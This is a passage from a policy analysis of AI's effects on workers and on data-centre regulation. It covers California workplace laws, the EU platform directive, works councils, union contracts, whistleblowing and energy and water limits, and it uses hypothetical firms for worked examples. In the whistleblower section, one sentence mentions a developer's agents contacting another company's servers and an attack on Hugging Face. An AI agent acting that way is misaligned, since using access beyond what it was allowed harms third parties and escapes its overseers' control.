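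National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that an earlier version, the 2025 bill, would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and required notice before an employer used most systems. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* puts the notice period at 30 days. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill would make contractors more expensive for small businesses. Newsom vetoed it, complaining of notification requirements for "even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025).

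Workers who receive a notice about every minor tool will stop reading the notices. But advance notice gives workers time to ask for changes before a system is running. Legislators could have required it only for software that assigns work or recommends dismissals.

A companion law on layoffs also ended up narrower than the unions' proposal. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial* (2026) reported that unions wanted 90 days' notice of AI-related layoffs that affected 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. SB 951, the law Newsom signed, instead adds information about automation to the notices California already required 60 days before a mass layoff of 50 or more people. If an employer replaced 30 office clerks with a model, the unions' version would have applied, but SB 951 probably wouldn't.

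Even so, Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, considers these laws some of the only protections of their kind in the country. Another of the laws bans AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions. In the US Senate, the No Robot Bosses Act would go further than SB 947 by also protecting job applicants, according to Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace*. The act would apply to private employers with at least 11 covered workers.

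### Being consulted: the EU's platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. If Rowan has an app that sends self-employed drivers to customers, the directive covers the app. The warehouse is harder to classify. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four conditions: the company provides a service at least partly by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work as an essential part of the service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many companies outside the gig economy may meet these conditions.

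Before introducing or substantially changing the drivers' software, Rowan would have to inform and consult their representatives. If it had more than 250 platform workers in the country, it would also have to pay for an expert to advise the representatives. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive also bans companies from dismissing workers by algorithm, tracking them off duty, or predicting whether they will join a union.

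Rowan could listen to every objection and then install the software unchanged. Consultation can still help when an employer doesn't know about a fault. If the expert noticed that the software lowered the scores of drivers who refused long night trips, Rowan might fix it to avoid accidents.

The directive also makes it easier for drivers to claim employee status. National law must presume that they are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) stresses that how people actually work matters more than the wording of their contracts.

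Only four of the 27 member states met the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, citing a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. According to Human Rights Watch, eight states, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November.

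The European Commission can take governments to court for implementing directives late. In 2025 the EU's court fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing an earlier directive, on whistleblowers. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute found the delays to the platform workers directive neither surprising nor dramatic, especially in countries with recent or coming elections. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that she was more worried the Czech government might use the directive to weaken labour protections in other sectors.

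A law passed on time may not change much either. Belgium and Spain both had presumptions of employment before the deadline. Social Europe reports that Belgium's barely helped misclassified workers, while Spain's gave labour inspectors power to punish platforms that broke the rules. So the number of inspectors may matter as much to Rowan's drivers as the date of the law.

### Having to agree: union contracts and works councils

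Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio couldn't give a writer an AI-generated draft and pay her less because she was only rewriting it. The studio had to tell her if any material it gave her came from AI, and couldn't require her to use AI. She could use it if the studio consented. The agreement didn't settle whether studios could train models on writers' scripts.

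Later contracts added other protections. Las Vegas hotel workers' contracts from late 2023 gave them $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminated their jobs. The American actors' union signed a video game agreement in 2025 that lets performers suspend their consent to new uses of their digital replicas during a strike. Without this right, a company could keep producing games during a strike by using the strikers' replicas. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief from the Economic Policy Institute, points out that unions have also negotiated limits on surveillance.

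These contracts depend on a union strong enough to win them. In Germany, workers in any private workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, whose rights are set by law. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and to decide when the working day starts and ends and how hours are spread over the week. Both parts of Rowan's software would therefore need the council's agreement.

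The council might accept automated shifts if everyone got the rota two weeks ahead, but refuse individual speed scores. If the two sides couldn't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair would decide. So the council can stop Rowan from acting alone, but can't block the software forever. Rowan must also hear the council's views before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. Since 2021, the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system, and the employer pays for the expert.

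The monitoring right doesn't cover every AI tool that affects workers. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT without its works council's agreement, because they used private accounts in a web browser and the employer couldn't see what they did. That makes sense for a rule about surveillance, but a tool can change or eliminate a job without monitoring anyone.

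### Sharing in the gains: Khanna's proposals

Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wants American workers to have a say over AI and a share of the gains. He set out seven principles in a speech at Stanford University on 20 February 2026, which he adapted as *We need a new tech social contract to reclaim AI from billionaires*, and revised them in April in *AI for the People* (Khanna, 2026). One principle is that "every large company must bargain with its workers". Khanna wants unions or elected representatives to make sure that displaced workers move into new roles, and that workers benefit through higher wages, profit sharing and shorter working weeks.

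Khanna doesn't define a "large company" or explain what happens if bargaining fails. If Rowan could end the talks and install the software anyway, the duty to bargain would be little more than a duty to consult. A neutral committee like Germany's would solve this. Electing representatives in non-union workplaces might also require a change in federal law, because the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars employers from dominating or financing organisations that negotiate for workers.

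Poorly designed profit sharing can also give workers a financial reason to accept layoffs. Suppose the software saves Rowan $2 million a year by cutting 40 jobs that cost $50,000 each. If Rowan gives half of that to the remaining 460 workers, each receives about $2,170 a year, and the 40 who lost their jobs get nothing. An agreement that paid for retraining and severance first would avoid this.

A shorter week spreads the benefit more evenly. If the software let people do 40 hours' work in 38, Rowan could give everyone two hours off at the same weekly pay without raising its labour cost per parcel. This depends on Rowan's workload staying fairly stable and on Rowan not using the extra capacity to cut jobs.

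For people who lose their jobs anyway, Khanna proposes a Future Workforce Administration that would employ Americans in public service. A wealth tax and a "token tax" on AI used by businesses that displace labour would pay for it. Officials would have to identify those businesses, which is hard when a company stops hiring instead of dismissing anyone. Angelo's *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI* (2026) describes a related "Work for America" plan to offer displaced workers federal jobs.

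Khanna has supported worker representation for years. He suggested putting workers on AI companies' boards in FedScoop's *Rep. Ro Khanna wants AI wealth to be redistributed*, an interview that predates the 2026 principles. This differs from having directors who represent the general public. Schneier and Sanders still cited the interview when they surveyed the Democrats' AI proposals in November 2026.

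### Does a say for workers slow adoption?

Employers mostly object to the delay. If Rowan negotiates with its works council for six months, it loses $1 million in savings, while a competitor without a council can start at once.

*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) gives this objection some support. It used a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found that those with a works council had less digital technology than otherwise similar ones. But councils seemed to encourage the technology where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that councils distinguish between technology that makes physical work easier and technology that monitors workers.

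*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, found, however, that German companies with worker directors built up more capital and outsourced less than those without. They weren't clearly less profitable, and they didn't pay higher wages. The study used a reform that ended the requirement to give workers a third of supervisory board seats in certain stock corporations founded after August 1994, while slightly older ones had to keep their worker directors. Companies founded just before and just after that date should otherwise be alike, so the comparison is much more convincing than one between companies that chose different boards.

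*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) found similar results in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. The study compared changes in those companies with changes in smaller ones. Productivity and capital per worker rose slightly, and wages and job quality improved a little at most. In Norway, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that workers in companies with employee directors earned more, but that company size and unionisation explained most of the difference.

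So a few seats on a board probably won't deter investors or bring workers much of the gains from AI. The directors in these studies were in a minority, and none of the studies covers the AI systems of 2026. The studies also provide little evidence about unions that can strike, which have more power both to raise wages and to delay projects. Rowan's best protection against a long delay would be a deadline after which the conciliation committee had to decide.

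### Young workers outside the bargain

Unions mainly represent people who already have jobs, but the clearest evidence of harm from AI concerns people starting their careers. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with those where it can do few. They also compare workers within the same company, so a company's bad year doesn't distort the result. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

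A 19% gap doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19% of the jobs. The gap would also be 19% if employment fell from 100 to 90 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 111 in the comparison group, and more than half of it would then come from the comparison group's growth.

Others doubt that AI is the main cause. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back. Programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, so a slump in junior programming jobs could look like an effect of AI. Comparing workers within the same company doesn't fully solve this problem if the company mainly stopped hiring programmers.

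Angelo reports that youth unemployment was 7.6% in April 2026, down from a peak of 9.2% in 2025. This is evidence against a general collapse in youth employment, but most young people don't work in the occupations most exposed to AI, so the overall rate could have fallen even if programming jobs declined.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It found practically no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. But its data ended in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work alone for hours.

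Forecasts of mass replacement rest on weaker evidence. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89% of fast food and counter workers. The estimate came from asking ChatGPT which tasks in official job descriptions a machine could perform. It doesn't show whether replacing the workers would be profitable or whether customers would accept it.

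AI has probably made it harder to get a first job in some occupations, without yet causing widespread unemployment. This is a problem for supporters of bargaining. If a contract protects Rowan's 30 clerks from dismissal, Rowan can stop hiring clerks and wait for the current ones to retire. No union member loses a job, and the graduates Rowan would have hired have no vote. A union can reduce the problem by negotiating a minimum number of trainee places each year, but it has to be willing to use some of its bargaining power for people who aren't members yet.

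Protecting jobs from AI can also hurt customers. Khanna wants human drivers to stay in charge of trucks even as self-driving systems "improve safety and efficiency", because 3.6 million truck drivers could lose their livelihoods. He compares them to airline pilots, who have to handle emergencies that the autopilot can't. The comparison works only as long as truck drivers handle emergencies that self-driving systems can't. If driverless trucks became safer than supervised ones, the rule would protect jobs but cause more deaths and raise the price of freight. Generous payments and retraining would help the drivers without those harms.

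The interests of workers and customers often coincide, though. California passed another law in 2026 requiring licensed health workers, not AI, to make decisions in clinical settings. This benefits nurses, and it also benefits patients when a nurse notices something the software missed. A regulator should still consider safety and prices separately, because the people who negotiate a contract have no duty to consider them.

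### Workplaces without a union

Only about 10% of American workers, and about 6% of those in the private sector, belong to a union, so most people in the position of Rowan's packers have nobody to negotiate for them. Despite their legal rights, German councils exist in fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces. These are mostly larger workplaces, so councils represent a much bigger share of employees.

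Supporters of collective bargaining want to make unions easier to form. The Economic Policy Institute recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would strengthen the right to organise and penalise employers who retaliate. Bargaining has some support in both parties. In a letter to the White House, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, called it "a central avenue" for shaping AI at work, according to FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*. According to the same article, the Trump administration has been especially hostile to bargaining by federal employees.

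Sectoral bargaining would cover more workers, because a union and an employers' association negotiate one agreement for a whole industry, such as all warehouses in a state, including those without union members. Rowan's competitors would have to follow the same rules, so Rowan wouldn't lose business by accepting them. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough during technological change.

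The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also proposes industry standard boards, where representatives of workers, employers and usually the public recommend or set minimum conditions. California already has such a council for large fast food chains. States can create these boards more easily than they can introduce sectoral bargaining, because federal law largely controls private-sector bargaining but lets states set minimum labour standards.

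A board that writes industry-wide rules can't anticipate every program. It could require advance notice, an independent check of dismissals and a share of the savings for retraining, but it couldn't sensibly decide how Rowan's software should weigh a missed Saturday shift. Someone in the warehouse would have to negotiate that, which is a reason to combine a board with elected representatives in each workplace.

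### Employees who report dangers

Giving workers at AI companies a say can also protect the public. Outside evaluators see the model and the records that the developer provides, but employees may know that managers ignored a warning or cut a test short.

In July 2024, OpenAI employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Someone testing the released model could have measured how often it gave dangerous answers, but couldn't have learned how the company had decided to release it. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* later also alleged that OpenAI had rushed testing.

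OpenAI employees had good reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, the company threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised it. For some employees, these shares were worth more than everything else they owned. OpenAI dropped the threat after the news site Vox reported it.

SB 53, California's frontier safety law, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At Alder, the very large developer, they would cover a biologist who tests models for knowledge of pathogens, but they might not cover a network engineer who sees Alder's agents contacting another company's servers. The engineer could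 still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she suspected a crime.

An engineer might have noticed the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI's managers did. A law protecting anyone who reports a serious danger in good faith, including contractors, would cover her. Her report could be mistaken or reveal secrets that would help an attacker, so she should be able to take it to a regulator or the company's licensed verifier, who could check it against the logs before anything became public.

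## Data centres: local consent and environmental limits

A data centre is one or more buildings that hold computers and the equipment to power and cool them. AI developers need somewhere to put their chips, just as employers need workers, so some towns have a bargaining position like a union's. Some residents want better terms from the companies that build data centres, and others don't want one nearby on any terms. A few politicians also see construction as the easiest point at which to slow AI down.

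### What a data centre takes and what it pays

Suppose Alder, the very large developer, wants to build a data centre in Millbrook, a town of 8,000 people. The site would draw a constant 100 megawatts (MW), which adds up to 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. About 70,000 Americans use that much, including their share of the electricity that shops and factories use, based on the averages in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

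The local electricity company would have to reserve 100 MW of grid capacity for Alder, and perhaps build a substation and new lines. Alder would also need land and probably water for cooling. The neighbours would hear the fans and breathe the exhaust from the backup generators.

In return, Millbrook would get property tax, many temporary construction jobs and far fewer permanent ones. Alder might also pay for roads or water pipes. But states often give up tax revenue to attract data centres. A 2024 Massachusetts law offered them a 20-year exemption from sales tax. At the state's 6.25% rate, this saves $62.5 million on every $1 billion of taxable equipment. Governor Maura Healey suspended applications for the exemption in June 2026, before the state had received any, according to GBH's *Healey slams brakes on data center tax incentives* (2026).

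### Electricity use and AI's share of it

Data centres also handle email, films and online banking, so their total electricity use includes more than AI. Our World in Data separates AI's use from the total with figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh.

| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
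| AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh | 465 TWh |
| Other data centres | 330 TWh | 480 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 945 TWh |
| All data centres' share of world electricity | 1.5% | 3% |

The projected growth in AI alone equals about 350 more sites the size of Alder's. The split is approximate because one building can do both kinds of work. Some analysts also think the IEA underestimates AI's growth. The Energy Institute, an industry body, gives a much higher total of 788 TWh for 2025, but that figure includes cryptocurrency mining.

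Two trends make the forecast uncertain. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But people are giving AI much harder tasks. A typical text question uses about 0.3 watt-hours, roughly what a television uses in ten seconds. A request that requires an AI agent to reason through many steps may use 50 watt-hours.

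The local concentration of data centres matters more to a town or a grid operator than their total electricity use worldwide. Data centres use about 5% of American electricity, but more than a quarter of Virginia's and more than a fifth of Ireland's.

### Zoning and community benefits agreements

A town's oldest power over construction is zoning, the local rules about what people may build where. If the rules don't allow a data centre on Alder's site, Alder needs an exemption or a rule change, and local officials can refuse. In September 2025, hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, about an exemption for a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. According to Understanding AI, more than 100 spoke against it, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m.

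Zoning is much weaker if the rules already allow data centres on industrial land. Officials then usually have to approve a plan that meets the published standards for noise, height and traffic. A town in this position has good reason to pass a temporary moratorium, which stops new approvals while the town rewrites its rules. More than 100 American communities had done so by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Sanders's office.

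A town willing to host the site can ask for a community benefits agreement, an enforceable contract under which the developer owes the host community payments or services. Schneier and Sanders want Congress to make such agreements a condition of federal energy and economic grants, with a minimum annual payment for each MWh a site uses. At a hypothetical $2 per MWh, Alder would owe Millbrook $1.75 million a year, or $219 per resident. At that rate, Alder would take more than 35 years to pay as much as Massachusetts would have given up in sales tax on $1 billion of Alder's equipment.

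Millbrook's ability to enforce the contract depends on its terms. A promise by Alder to be "a good neighbour" is too vague for a court to measure. The contract could instead require Alder to keep noise at the nearest house below 45 decibels at night, which the town can check with a sound meter, and to pay $10,000 for each night it fails. Alder may also build the site through a subsidiary with few assets, so Millbrook should insist that the parent company guarantee the payments. The contract should also bind any later owner. Schneier and Sanders cite a British developer that secured more than £200 million in public guarantees and then retreated from its promises to use renewable energy. To avoid this, officials can withhold the guarantees until the developer has signed contracts for renewable power.

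The table compares these powers with three measures from 2026 that involve a higher level of government.

| Measure | Who can refuse | On what ground | What the town can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Local officials | The project breaks local land-use rules | Conditions in the permit |
| Community benefits agreement | Anyone whose signature the developer needs | Any | The contract, in court |
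| Massachusetts order | State permitting agencies | The developer has no acceptable agreement or falls short of state standards | The agreement and local rules |
| Texas pause | The grid operator and, for two months, the environmental agency | An audit is unfinished | Nothing new |
| Federal moratorium bill | Congress | It has not yet passed the required AI laws | Nothing new during the ban; later, a power to approve or reject |

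### The Massachusetts order

Healey signed Executive Order 658 on 8 September 2026. It covers new data centres with peak demand above 25 MW, and expansions that add more than 25 MW. State agencies may not issue permits until the developer has met the state's standards on energy, water, noise and other matters, and submitted a community benefits agreement. "Unless a community says yes to a data center, we are saying no," Healey said, according to WHDH's *Healey signs order requiring data centers to receive local approval*.

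The order may not go that far. Pierce Atwood's *Governor Healey Issues Executive Order Establishing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the agreement must be with "key stakeholders" and that a state environmental justice office alone decides whether it meets the guidelines. Suppose Millbrook's council opposes the site, but a residents' association and a construction union sign an agreement with Alder. If the state office accepts them as the key stakeholders, Alder could satisfy this part of the order without the council. The council could still use only the zoning powers it had before the order. The state could remove the doubt by requiring a vote of the council or the residents.

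GBH's *Data centers will be subjected to local approvals under Healey order* (2026) reports that the order also bans non-disclosure agreements between state agencies and data centre companies. The state's standards only advise towns against signing them. Towns probably need the ban more than the state does, because a council can't find out whether residents agree to a data centre if it can't tell them who is building it or how much water it will use.

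Pierce Atwood warns that an executive order can't change state or municipal law. If Alder met every legal requirement and an agency still withheld its permit, Alder could argue in court that the agency had no authority to withhold it. A later governor could also cancel the order. A statute would be safer. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Gov. Healey Data Center Executive Order Can Strengthen Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) called for stronger data centre rules in an energy bill that the two houses were still negotiating in September. Conservation Law Foundation's *Healey Executive Order Strengthens Data Center Safeguards, but Gaps Remain* (2026) says the order does nothing about harm from existing sites.

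### The Texas pause

Texas instead limited access to the electricity grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting for a connection. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, suspended its first group study of large users the same day. ERCOT also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to start operating. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits as well.

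The pause did not apply to sites under construction that already had approval to connect, to sites with their own power plants, or to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

It also gave towns no vote. ERCOT asked developers about water, noise, ownership and tax breaks, but Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) reports that state regulators admitted they had no explicit authority over these matters. They relied on voluntary statements from the developers. By early November, ERCOT had replies from 93% of 465 projects, but the accuracy of those replies depends on the developers' honesty.

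The environmental agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, before ERCOT had published its findings. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, protested that communities hadn't seen the results, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The grid pause apparently continued, with no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. By then Abbott had lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws.

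The audit had a sound purpose. In August, ERCOT's queue reportedly held more than 1,800 projects requesting a total of 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places and build in one. If ERCOT plans for all of them, customers may pay for power lines that nobody uses. By September, ERCOT had excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first study.

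A deposit deters speculative applications more cheaply than an audit does. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large users had to put up $50,000 per MW to enter the study, which would be $5 million for Alder. But its lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT's process. One option is a gas plant on the site. The IEA estimates that a reliable supply requires gas capacity 30% to 70% above a site's demand, so Alder would need 130 to 170 MW. A pause meant to protect communities could therefore leave Millbrook with a power station as well as a data centre.

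### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide, including work already under way. It defines an AI data centre as any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or any other site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or computer racks that use very large amounts of power. The bill makes no exception for universities or public computing programmes, and the ban could cover even a large supercomputer for weather forecasting.

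The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted the ban:

- The federal government approves AI products before release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth, which Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund is meant to achieve.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs.
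- Affected communities can approve or reject each new data centre.

The last condition would give towns more power than the Massachusetts order does, but only after the moratorium. Until then, a town that wanted a data centre couldn't have one. The bill also doesn't define who counts as affected. If Millbrook approves the site but a neighbouring town on the same river rejects it, Congress would have to decide whose vote counts.

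Portuondo and Davidson (2026) noted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill*, on the day the bill was announced, that it had little chance in the 2025–2026 Congress. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

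### Disclosure of energy and water use

The moratorium bill contains a more modest measure that Congress could pass separately. Every quarter, the Energy Secretary would publish each AI data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and number of jobs. Inspectors could check the figures. Millbrook could then look up how a similar site had performed elsewhere before signing anything.

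The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this to the AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. The form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice covers the energy used in training, but for everyday operation it covers only the amount of computation. Our World in Data concludes that running models probably uses far more energy than training them, so the form probably leaves out most of the energy a model uses.

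A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, covers buildings. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report annually on their energy and water use, reuse of waste heat and share of renewable energy. The EU's public database gives only totals, so residents can't use it to look up a nearby site. Reporting helps only if someone acts on the figures, but the directive also changes what operators do. It requires data centres above 1 megawatt to use their waste heat, for example in nearby homes, unless they can show that this isn't feasible.

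### Matching consumption with clean power

The Massachusetts order requires large new data centres to match their annual electricity consumption with new clean generation. The requirement for new generation matters because if Alder bought the output of an existing wind farm, the farm's previous customers would have to get their power elsewhere, perhaps from gas.

Annual matching is a weak standard because it doesn't account for when the power is generated. Suppose Alder matches its 876,000 MWh with solar panels that produce for ten hours a day. The panels have to average 240 MW during those hours, of which Alder's site uses 100 MW and other customers use 140 MW. For the remaining 14 hours, the site runs on whatever else the grid supplies. Alder has matched 100% of its consumption over the year, but its solar panels cover the site for at most 10 hours in 24, or about 42% of its consumption.

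The effect on emissions depends on what the solar power replaces. If gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh supply Alder's power at night, they emit about 204,000 tonnes a year. If Alder's surplus solar power replaces the same amount of gas power during the day, annual matching fully offsets those emissions. But on a grid that already has plenty of solar power at midday, much of the surplus replaces other clean power, and most of the 204,000 tonnes is not offset.

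Hourly matching would prevent this. Alder would need either batteries able to deliver 1,400 MWh every night, plus backup for cloudy weeks, or a mixture of solar and wind, hydroelectric or nuclear power. Schneier and Sanders want to require storage as well as new clean generation. This would cost Alder more, and a requirement for every hour of the year could be very expensive because the last few hours are the hardest to cover. A target of 90% of hours would probably achieve most of the benefit.

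Massachusetts also lets a data centre pay a fee if it doesn't buy enough clean power. The fee goes into a fund that lowers other customers' electricity costs. If the fee were $20 per MWh and new clean power cost Alder $30 per MWh more than ordinary power, Alder would pay the fee, up to $17.5 million a year. This would lower residents' bills a little but not Alder's emissions. The fee helps the environment only if it is higher than the extra cost of clean power.

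### Household electricity bills

The IEA explains why a data centre can either raise or lower everyone's electricity bills. Suppose the grid around Millbrook costs $300 million a year to run and its customers use 3 million MWh, so they pay $100 per MWh. The table shows what they would pay after Alder arrives, if everyone shared all the costs equally.

| Situation | Annual cost | Electricity sold | Cost per MWh |
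|---|---|---|---|
| Before Alder | $300 million | 3 million MWh | $100 |
| The grid has spare capacity | $300 million | 3.876 million MWh | $77 |
| The grid needs upgrades | $420 million | 3.876 million MWh | $108 |
| Alder leaves after the upgrades | $420 million | 3 million MWh | $140 |

The evidence from the United States fits this pattern. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown since 2019 tended to have smaller price rises than other states. But most of that growth came before the largest AI data centres. PJM, a grid that serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., had much less spare capacity. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of a single auction for generating capacity to data centres, including some that hadn't been built yet. Customers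 pay those costs through their bills. So Millbrook can't rely on a national average to predict whether its bills will rise.

Regulators can protect households by charging new users for the equipment those users need. Under a standard contract that Texas regulators proposed in November 2026, a large user would pay the full cost of its connection and a minimum bill based on the demand it reserves. The minimum bill discourages Alder from reserving 200 MW that it may not need. A proposed law published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts would also make data centres pay for equipment that is no longer needed when they close, which is the danger in the last row of the table.

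Such contracts don't solve the whole problem, because Alder buys its electricity in the same market as everyone else. If its demand forces the grid to run more expensive power plants, prices can rise for households even though Alder paid for every cable. It helps to require Alder either to add new generation or to cut its use when supplies run short. Since 2025, Texas law has required users of 75 MW or more to make such cuts, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

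### Water

Water is the most common objection to data centres in American press reports and probably the most exaggerated. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned it. Yet Understanding AI finds that data centres use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure. Even Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, an essay hostile to the industry, puts data centres' share of the world's freshwater consumption at 0.1%, compared with 90% for agriculture, and notes that a golf course uses about as much as many large data centres.

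These comparisons are accurate globally but can mislead a small town. If Alder's cooling system evaporated one litre of water per kilowatt-hour, an invented but plausible figure, it would use 2.4 million litres a day. The average American uses about 300 litres a day at home, so the site would use as much as all of Millbrook's 8,000 residents use at home. A large river could easily supply this, but the town's wells might not during a drought.

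Closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, can solve most of the water problem. It often needs more electricity, so a town that insists on it may reduce water use but raise emissions. This is sensible where water is scarce and electricity is clean, but not beside a large lake on a grid that burns coal. Massachusetts handles this reasonably well in its *Healey-Driscoll Administration Statement of Expectations for Responsible Data Center Development*, where it lists closed-loop systems as one example and asks developers to show that there is enough water without harming existing users.

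### What a moratorium would do to AI

The sponsors of the federal bill want it to slow the development of AI. A freeze on construction would eventually do this, but it might affect ordinary users first.

Our World in Data cites an Epoch AI estimate that training Grok 4, a large model from 2025, took 0.31 TWh. Alder's 100 MW site could supply that in a little over four months. Epoch AI notes that the final training run follows a much longer period of research, so the whole project uses more electricity. Even so, the largest developers already have enough capacity to keep training if they are willing to divert it from their customers.

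Suppose Alder has 1,000 MW of data centres, using 300 MW for research and training and 700 MW to serve the public, and demand for its service rises by half. Alder would normally build another 350 MW, but under a moratorium it would have to raise prices, limit free accounts or train less. A developer racing its competitors would probably protect its training, so the clerk who uses a free chatbot to look for work would lose out before Alder's researchers did. Elm, the startup with a model for dentists, would pay more for computing power, while Alder's existing buildings would become more valuable because nobody could build new ones.

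More efficient software would reduce the effect, and so would newer chips, unless installing them counted as a forbidden "upgrade", a term the bill doesn't define. A strict reading would slow AI much more, but would also stop operators from replacing old equipment with chips that use less electricity for the same work.

Construction could also move abroad. McCarthy (2026), in *Data centers use more power in the US*, reports that American sites accounted for nearly 40% of data centres' electricity use in 2025, so most of the industry is already elsewhere. The sponsors foresaw this, and their bill would ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Since no country has such laws, the ban would initially cover almost the whole world. It would hurt foreign developers that depend on American technology and give China and others a strong reason to make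 their own. If the sites moved to countries that burn more coal, emissions would rise.

Emissions alone wouldn't justify a ban on building data centres. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total. Truthdig calculates that even on a high forecast, AI would account for just under 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Requiring data centres to use clean power would address their emissions more directly than a ban would.

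### Slowing AI through planning law

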